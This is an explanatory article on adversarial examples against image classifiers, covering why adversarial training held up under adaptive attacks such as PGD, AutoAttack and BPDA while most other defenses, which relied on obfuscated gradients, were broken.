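# Why adversarial training withstood years of adaptive attacks while most defenses fell

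## What are adversarial examples, and how is a defense tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a label. Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, give a typical case. A network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. An attacker adds a pattern of noise, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, and the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. The two photographs look the same to a person. The attacker computes the noise from the network rather than choosing it at random. Mądry and Kolter compare such patterns to a needle in a haystack.

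Researchers had fooled spam filters in a similar way by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks, according to a survey of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Thousands of papers followed, many proposing defenses, and most of the defenses failed once someone attacked them seriously. Two kinds have largely held up. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples newly computed against its current weights, each paired with its correct label. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given prediction.

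### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits could replace the picture with a different one, or flip bits in the network's weights. In most of this research, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model (the "white-box" setting) and may change the input only a little.

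The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that combines the changes to individual pixel values into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The standard test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A budget of ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. The attack is powerful because it can change all 3,072 numbers by the full 8 at once, and these faint changes can all push the network's output the same way.

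Papers write this budget in different ways. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made adversarial training a serious defense, writes it as 8. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) writes it as 0.031, because it rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Apart from rounding, the two numbers describe the same budget.

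On that rescaled range, a common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within it, an attacker could change every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, or change a single value by 127 levels. The two norms therefore permit different attacks, and a defense built for one may do little against the other.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted both of these budgets for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, because they wanted limits small enough that a picture's true label shouldn't change. A budget can be too large for that. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniform gray, and no classifier can be robust to that.

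Real attackers have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited but defend them because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Passing the test is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

Once the threat model is fixed, two numbers describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget, so an image counts as an error if even one such change causes a wrong label. The budget includes making no change, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

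The gap between clean and robust accuracy is often large. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it reached 99.2% clean accuracy. Under a simple attack with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell to 6.4%. Defended models are much more robust but less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled the figures for 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's 8/255 list. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% measured robust accuracy. The most robust of them has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy.

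### Projected gradient descent, with numbers

Attackers use optimization to search for a perturbation that raises the loss $L$, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

The most common way to do this is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is slightly off, since the attacker climbs.) For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

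$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where:

- $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient: for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value goes up.
- The sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size $\alpha$. Under an ℓ∞ limit each pixel has its own allowance, and moving an unimportant pixel less would save nothing.
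- $\Pi$ is the projection. It clips any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. Implementations also keep values within the valid range for pixels.

The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget.

A toy case makes this concrete. Take an "image" of two pixels, with values 120 and 100, and a classifier that computes

score = 3 × (first pixel) − 2 × (second pixel) − 125

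and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The original scores 360 − 200 − 125 = 35, so the answer is "cat", which is correct. The loss goes up as the score goes down, so the signs of its gradient are minus for the first pixel and plus for the second. Let ε be 8 and the step size 5, and start from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple.

- **Step 1.** The pixels move to 115 and 105. Both are within 8 of where they started, so the projection does nothing. The score is 10, still "cat".
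- **Step 2.** The pixels move to 110 and 110, which is 10 away from the original in each case and over budget. The projection pulls them back to 112 and 108. The score is −5, and the answer is now "dog".
- **Step 3.** The pixels move to 107 and 113, and the projection returns them to 112 and 108. The attack has reached a corner of the allowed set and stays there.

This classifier is simple enough to check that no attack could have done better. Each pixel can move by at most 8, so the score can fall by at most 8 × (3 + 2) = 40, from 35 to −5. With a budget of 6, the score could fall by at most 30, to 5, so this calculation is a simple certificate that no attack within that budget can change the answer from "cat".

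In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, so PGD can settle on a local peak of the loss while a higher one exists elsewhere within the budget. PGD still takes little enough compute that Mądry and colleagues could run it inside every training step for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. Training adjusted the weights to minimize the same loss that the attack maximized by changing the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs much less compute, takes a single step of size ε.

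### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a typical large network exactly. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, and exact methods don't scale to large models. Random trials are no substitute because they can miss rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Researchers can instead find upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy.

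The share of images that a model still classifies correctly under an attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If the attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the model is certainly not robust on that image. If it finds none, one may still exist that the search missed, so true robust accuracy may be well below the bound.

A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on how well the attack searches. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. With the same weights and perturbation budget throughout, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten points. Even the 45.8% is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

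If a method proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct prediction for an image, that image is safe. If the proof fails, the image may be vulnerable, or the method may have been too coarse to tell. Certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and proved safe, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing about images that weren't checked.

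A chapter of Kolter and Mądry's online tutorial, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, gives both figures for a small MNIST network trained for certification, at a budget of 0.1. PGD caused errors on 7.79% of the test digits, and the proof showed that no attack within the budget could cause errors on more than 9.67%. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 90.33% and 92.21%. The range is almost useless for another network in the chapter, which was adversarially trained. It made errors on only 2.86% of digits under a forty-step PGD attack, but the same proof method couldn't certify a single digit. On that evidence, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 97%. The proof method gives no useful bound on a network that wasn't trained for it, so the second network may well be the more robust of the two.

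Occasionally the upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from certification are equal. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) expressed the question of whether an image has an adversarial example in a form that an exact solver can handle. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified that the rest had none, so the network's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. For the larger networks usually compared on CIFAR-10, the published figure is nearly always an upper bound from an attack, and how close it is to the true robust accuracy depends on how good the attack was.

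### Why the attacker gets to know the defense

An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, with full knowledge of how it works. Giving the attacker this knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design, because designs leak. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender some secrets if, like encryption keys, they are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, since an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

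A new defense can also make existing attacks fail by accident, because those attacks were tuned on earlier defenses. Suppose the owner of the two-pixel classifier adds a step that rounds each pixel to the nearest ten before computing the score. Rounding leaves the original image unchanged, so it is still classified as "cat". Because rounding is flat almost everywhere, the gradient is now zero, PGD has no direction to move in, and the defense looks perfect in the test. But the earlier adversarial image, 112 and 108, rounds to 110 and 110 and scores −15, so it works even better than before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where the gradients stop helping the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

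Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. But the attacker must stay within the threat model that the defense claimed. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack outside that limit may show that the defense has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the paper's claim.

By 2020 most researchers proposing defenses accepted all this and ran adaptive attacks on their own work. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defenses they tested. These were recent defenses from leading conferences, and nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation.

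The same year, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and has since become the standard minimum test. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and identified several more broken defenses, but still described adversarial training as "one of the few approaches which could not be defeated so far". In 2025, NIST also listed adversarial training as resilient, alongside randomized smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training lacks the mathematical proof behind the certificates those two methods provide, but it had faced attackers with the same full knowledge as those who broke other defenses.

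## How much of its reported accuracy did adversarial training lose?

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with PGD or a similar multi-step attack typically lost three to four percentage points of robust accuracy between the figure first reported and the lowest anyone later found for the same network. Most of this loss was known by 2020, and networks published since then have lost almost nothing. Some loss is normal, because attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In 2017, nobody knew whether the accuracy would stop falling after a few points or drop to zero, as it did for many other defenses.

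### Two public contests

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with forty PGD steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The network scored 95.6% against FGSM and 91.8% against a single run of 100-step PGD. When they repeated that run from twenty random starting points and counted an image as an error if any run succeeded, the score fell to 89.3%. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much stronger adversarial examples than PGD, and invited other researchers to try.

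The invitation became two contests, *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The organizers published the training code and each network's architecture but at first kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the organizers checked that every change stayed within the budget. Attackers had little success without the weights. The best MNIST entry left the network with 92.76% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 63.39%, from an attack that the organizers had supplied as a reference point.

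In late 2017, Mądry and colleagues released their models' weights and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks. Their own strongest attack on the MNIST model, 100-step PGD with fifty random restarts, reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. Over almost four years, twelve outside submissions lowered that to 88.00%, a loss of 162 images out of 10,000. One attack had already reached 88.06% by February 2019, so the last two and a half years of submissions broke only six more images. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.25%. Mądry's group stopped taking submissions in May 2022.

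The CIFAR-10 contest used a separate network trained by the original paper's method, so its figures differ slightly from the paper's 45.8%. The network's accuracy started at 47.04% against twenty steps of PGD. In August 2018, according to Mądry and colleagues' leaderboard, Tianhang Zheng lowered it to 45.21% by running the same attack from ten random starting points, and to 44.71% with an attack of a different design.

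That same year Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They ran gradient descent on each until the attack converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. The attacks reduced six of the nine to 9% accuracy or lower. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still had 47% accuracy, and they wrote that their attacks "do not invalidate the claims in the paper". They added that the original evaluation had included every check they recommend for spotting gradients that mislead an attacker. They cautioned that adversarial training had proved hard to scale to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and that a network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations gains limited protection under other norms.

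Zheng's entries show that attacks could push accuracy below their 47%. But three points is a small drop from a first test, given that several teams attacked the model with full access to the weights.

### The audit of 2020

The contests covered one research group's networks. Croce and Hein widened the test to models from 35 papers with AutoAttack, whose four components are:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, the loss that most networks train on. This is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, run once for 100 steps.
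- Targeted Auto-PGD on a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It makes nine runs, each steering the image toward a different wrong class.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the worst change within a fixed budget. It also makes nine runs, one per wrong class.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps what helps. It sees only the network's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries, and needs no gradients.

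An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks guards against any one of them performing badly on a particular model. On some models, the cross-entropy attack was as much as 89 points worse than the best of the four, and Square Attack as much as 70 points worse, but at least one attack always worked well.

Of the 49 models that give the same output every time for the same image, 48 scored below the accuracy reported in their own papers, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. The networks trained with multi-step attacks lost much less of their reported accuracy. Seven of those tested on CIFAR-10 show the range of methods. One is the contest network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), changes the loss that training minimizes. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added extra training images, and Hendrycks and colleagues (2019)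 started from a network already trained on other data. Rice and colleagues (2020) studied overfitting in adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) released their network with a software library, and Shafahi and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to train with less computation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Erosion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
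| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% | 2.48 |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | 4.58 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% | 4.04 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% | 4.72 |
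| Mądry and colleagues (MNIST) | 98.53% | 89.62% | 88.50% | 1.12 |

The robust accuracy of the seven CIFAR-10 networks fell by 3.59 points on average, from 54.4% to 50.8%. Shafahi and colleagues' network did worst, but it still kept about nine tenths of its reported robust accuracy. Networks trained with weaker attacks lost far more, some over 20 points.

The small losses were mainly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures in a hundred classes, a network by Rice and colleagues fell from 28.1% to 18.95%, losing about a third of its reported accuracy. The attack's cross-entropy component alone took it to 20.57%, so the original test was probably weak. A network by Hendrycks and colleagues lost 5.08 points on CIFAR-100, and one by Engstrom and colleagues lost 5.78 on ImageNet. Even the worst of these networks kept most of its robustness.

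### Where the missing points went

Croce and Hein blame the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of the usual PGD test. The contests suggest that the test also uses too few random restarts.

An attacker using a fixed step size has to compromise, because large steps cover the allowed region quickly but jump over peaks in the loss, while small steps climb well but stay near where they started. Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with a fixed-step version on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and on TRADES networks. They tried seven fixed step sizes for 1,000 steps each, and all of them levelled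 off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached.

The trouble with cross-entropy takes a little algebra. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $y$ is the correct class, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so both terms vanish.

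Suppose a three-class network gives scores of 10, 8 and 2, with the correct class first. It assigns that class a probability $p_y$ of 88%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answer for any image, so it is exactly as robust as before. But $p_y$ now differs from 1 by about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

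The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25 both before and after the multiplication.

Some published networks have this problem. On a model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while targeted Auto-PGD with DLR lowered it to 41.16%. Across all 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%.

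For the seven CIFAR-10 networks in the table, though, the loss function made almost no difference. Averaging the component scores that Croce and Hein publish for them gives this breakdown:

| Attack | Average robust accuracy of the seven networks |
|---|---|
| Tests in the original papers | 54.41% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, one run | 53.05% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, five random restarts | 52.94% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, nine target classes | 50.89% |
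| All four components of AutoAttack | 50.82% |

Better optimization of the usual cross-entropy loss accounts for about 1.4 of the 3.6 lost points. This figure combines the effects of step size, number of steps and number of restarts, because each paper had used different test settings. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points, even with extra restarts. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn lowered it by two more points. A plausible reason is that an untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class seems closest at the start and can get stuck, even when it could have reached a different class.

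The share of lost accuracy due to better optimization varies by network. For Mądry and colleagues' contest network, better optimization of cross-entropy explains 2.3 of the 3 points lost, and Zheng had already found 1.8 of those just by using ten restarts.

FAB and Square Attack together lowered accuracy on the seven networks by less than a tenth of a point beyond Auto-PGD. If the networks' gradients had pointed away from adversarial examples, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have found many that Auto-PGD missed. Gradients are a somewhat worse guide on MNIST, where Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, two points below the result of either version of Auto-PGD. Even so, the whole ensemble's result was only 1.12 points below the accuracy measured in 2017 using PGD with fifty restarts.

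### Why later networks lost almost nothing

Once AutoAttack existed, researchers could run it before publishing, so their reported figures already reflected the drop that an audit would have found. A hard test before publication had a similar effect for one of the 49 models in the audit. Qin and colleagues (2019) had evaluated their network with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 steps. They reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack got 52.84% with much less computation. It was the only model whose reported figure AutoAttack did not lower.

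RobustBench publishes two numbers for each network, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, the lowest that any valid attack has produced. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list for a budget of 8/255 had 99 entries, and the two numbers were identical for 83 of them. For another eleven, the best known figure was lower by 0.01 to 0.13 points. All eleven of these figures came from the networks' own authors, who had run AutoAttack together with MultiTargeted, an attack that targets the wrong classes one at a time. These eleven networks lost none of their reported accuracy, because the authors had already reported the lowest figure on record.

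The same list ranks the old contest network 79th, still at 44.04%. The highest robust accuracy on the list is 73.71%, for a much larger network from 2024 that trained on 300 million additional synthetic images and has 93.68% clean accuracy. That is almost 30 points above the 2017 network, whose own measured robustness has fallen by three points since 2017.

Most of the larger corrections on RobustBench, including its CIFAR-100 list, are to networks with an added component. One such component, MeanSparse, is an operator inserted after adversarial training to remove small variations in the network's internal signals. Another team attached a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares each modified network with the one it was built on.

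| Added component | Original network, best known | Modified network, AutoAttack | Modified network, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition seems to help by one to five points under AutoAttack, but every modified network scores lower than the network without the addition once the attack is adapted to it. Against MeanSparse, the attackers used Auto-PGD but replaced the operator with a smoother substitute when computing gradients, much as an attacker could ignore the rounding step in the two-pixel example. Against the ODE block, adversarial examples computed on the original network were enough. In all four cases, the remaining robustness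 was roughly what adversarial training had already supplied.

Researchers still propose such additions. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the final layer of adversarially trained networks with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class. Wang acknowledges that this design makes standard gradient attacks ineffective, and so tests it with AutoAttack plus attacks computed on several substitute models, including the original network. Given the MeanSparse and ODE results, a gain of a few points from such a component needs confirmation by outside attackers.

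### Attacks newer than AutoAttack

Several groups have tried attacks stronger than AutoAttack. These tests matter when the reported figure is itself an AutoAttack score, because agreement between the two may otherwise mean only that nobody has tried anything stronger.

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used an algorithm to choose the attacks. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per extra step. They built their ℓ∞ ensemble using a network that ranked only 49th on RobustBench, then ran it unchanged on leading defenses. This ensemble and a similar one for ℓ2 produced the lowest accuracy yet reported for 29 of 45 defenses, but the reductions were tiny. Among the first ten CIFAR-10 networks in their ℓ∞ results, the largest drop from the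 previous lowest figure was 0.09 percentage points, or nine images out of 10,000. The most robust network at the time went from 66.56% to 66.53%.

RobustBench's lowest robust accuracy figures for two ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks come from MALT, an attack that Melamed and colleagues published in 2024. These figures are 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's.

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues reported on ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. They selected the attacks using 17 defended networks and tested the ensembles on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. Under ℓ∞, their largest ensemble could use up to 12,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used fewer than 6,700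 on average for any of the 13 networks. AutoAttack still did better by 0.2 points on average. The comparison favors AutoAttack a little because the ensembles were tuned to do well across all query budgets, not just the standard one. Still, nearly doubling the computation did not reveal many adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed.

Under ℓ2, the new ensemble lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. But none of those 13 networks had trained against ℓ2 attacks, and their designers had not claimed ℓ2 robustness. Twelve had trained for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ0, a norm that counts how many pixels change. The biggest difference was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble. On the four CIFAR-10 networks that did train for ℓ2, all among the 17 used to select the attacks, the two results agree to within 0.1 points,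 which is a single image.

Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and warn that their ensembles can't fairly test a defense that hides its gradients. This limitation matters less for ordinary adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, because in 2020 adding Square Attack and FAB lowered their measured accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

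## Why did most other defenses fail, and does adversarial training avoid the cause?

Most of the defenses that failed left the network's errors in place and only made them harder to find by following the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients when it results from a defense's design. In 2018 they examined nine ICLR defenses and found obfuscated gradients in seven, of which they broke six completely and one partly. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

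Hidden gradients explain much, but not all, of why most other defenses failed and adversarial training did not. Some later defenses had usable gradients and were still broken, and adversarial training can itself hide gradients, as it does on MNIST.

### How the 2018 defenses hid their gradients

To compute a gradient, software runs the network forward from the pixels to the loss. It then works backward, multiplying the slopes of all the steps, so one bad slope can spoil the result.

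Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when some step has no slope or a misleading one. Guo and colleagues (2018) defended ImageNet classifiers by altering each picture before classifying it. Their methods included JPEG compression, reducing the number of color levels, and rebuilding the picture from small patches of unmodified images. The best method kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

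Athalye and colleagues recovered the gradient with a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the alteration and $f$ the classifier. The altered picture $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, so the slope of $g$ should be close to 1, and

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attack applies the alteration on the forward pass, but computes the backward pass as if the alteration had changed nothing, just as the attacker ignores the rounding in the two-pixel classifier. Some of the alterations involved random choices, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

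Gradients are stochastic when a defense makes random choices while classifying. An attack step that suits one random draw may be useless for the next. Attackers usually solve this by averaging the gradients from many draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. Xie and colleagues (2018) resized each picture by a random amount and padded its edges. They dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced their defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

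Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) was harder to assess. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues took a trained network, randomly switched off units in each layer, mostly those with weak signals, and scaled up the rest. They tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws of the pruning and reported 0% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

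The obfuscated gradients attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) targeted a weakened copy of the defense. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that SAP should average the network's output over many runs, which Carlini's copy did not do. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without averaging, he had to double the number of random picks per layer. SAP keeps a unit if at least one of $r$ picks lands on it. In a layer of 1,000 units with equal signals, $r = 1000$ keeps each unit with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Doubling $r$ raises that to 86%, which leaves much less randomness.

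The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, even with more than 10,000 steps. But adversarial examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time, so the errors were still there. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, with pruning on for the forward pass and off for the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion that the defense was broken was right, but for two years the published attack didn't support it.

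Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, where many slopes multiply. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about $10^{30}$. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues (2018), has such a chain. It uses a model of what real pictures look like to move each input to a more probable picture nearby. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and thought it impractical to attack the whole chain. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% with BPDA, which avoids computing the chain's slopes.

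The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues (2018) tested on MNIST. It replaces each input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own images, a method they call reparameterization, and always found an adversarial one close to the original. If Defense-GAN worked perfectly, it would leave such an image unchanged and misclassify it. In practice it only approximates the closest image, which disrupts the attack. Another attack, BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving the defense with 55% accuracy.

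### Does adversarial training show signs of hidden gradients?

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

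None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. For example, an attacker with access to the gradients can always ignore them, so having them should never make the attack weaker.

Verma and Swami (2019) missed one of these signs in their results. They combined many small networks into one classifier and reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture gray, so accuracy should be no better than chance. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a sequence of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed the unstable steps, changed the loss and targeted each wrong class in turn, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

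Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks on adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that it doesn't obfuscate gradients. The CIFAR-10 results fit that conclusion. Twenty steps of PGD lowered accuracy more than one step did, attackers with the network's weights did far better than those without, and gradient-free attacks barely lowered accuracy further.

The list of signs may not catch every case of masking, so researchers have also measured the shape of the loss directly.

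### Adversarial training makes the loss smoother

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how much the loss curves as the pixels change, using the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these eigenvalues. Each measures the curvature in one direction, and zero means the loss doesn't curve in that direction. They trained an ordinary network for 20 more passes through the data, using adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The average curvature around 100 test images dropped sharply.

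Simple attacks then worked almost as well as thorough ones. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 4/255, half the usual one.

| Attack | Ordinary network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty steps of PGD lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 38 points more than a single step did. After fine-tuning, the difference was only four points.

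Lower curvature makes errors easier to find, but it also moves them further away. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the network makes a mistake, and the gradient $g$ points in the direction of greatest curvature, $\nu$. If a quadratic curve describes the loss well, the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error has length

$$\|r^*\| = \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

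If $\|g\|$ and $c$ are both 1, this length is almost 1 when $\nu$ is near zero, 1/2 when $\nu$ is 4, and 1/3 when $\nu$ is 12. The assumption about direction is roughly right for the fine-tuned network, whose gradient had an average alignment of 0.90 (1 would be perfect) with the direction of greatest curvature. So high curvature can make a network less robust while making it look more robust to a weak attack.

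Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far off the gradient's prediction of the loss can be anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{T}\nabla_x \ell(x) \right|$$

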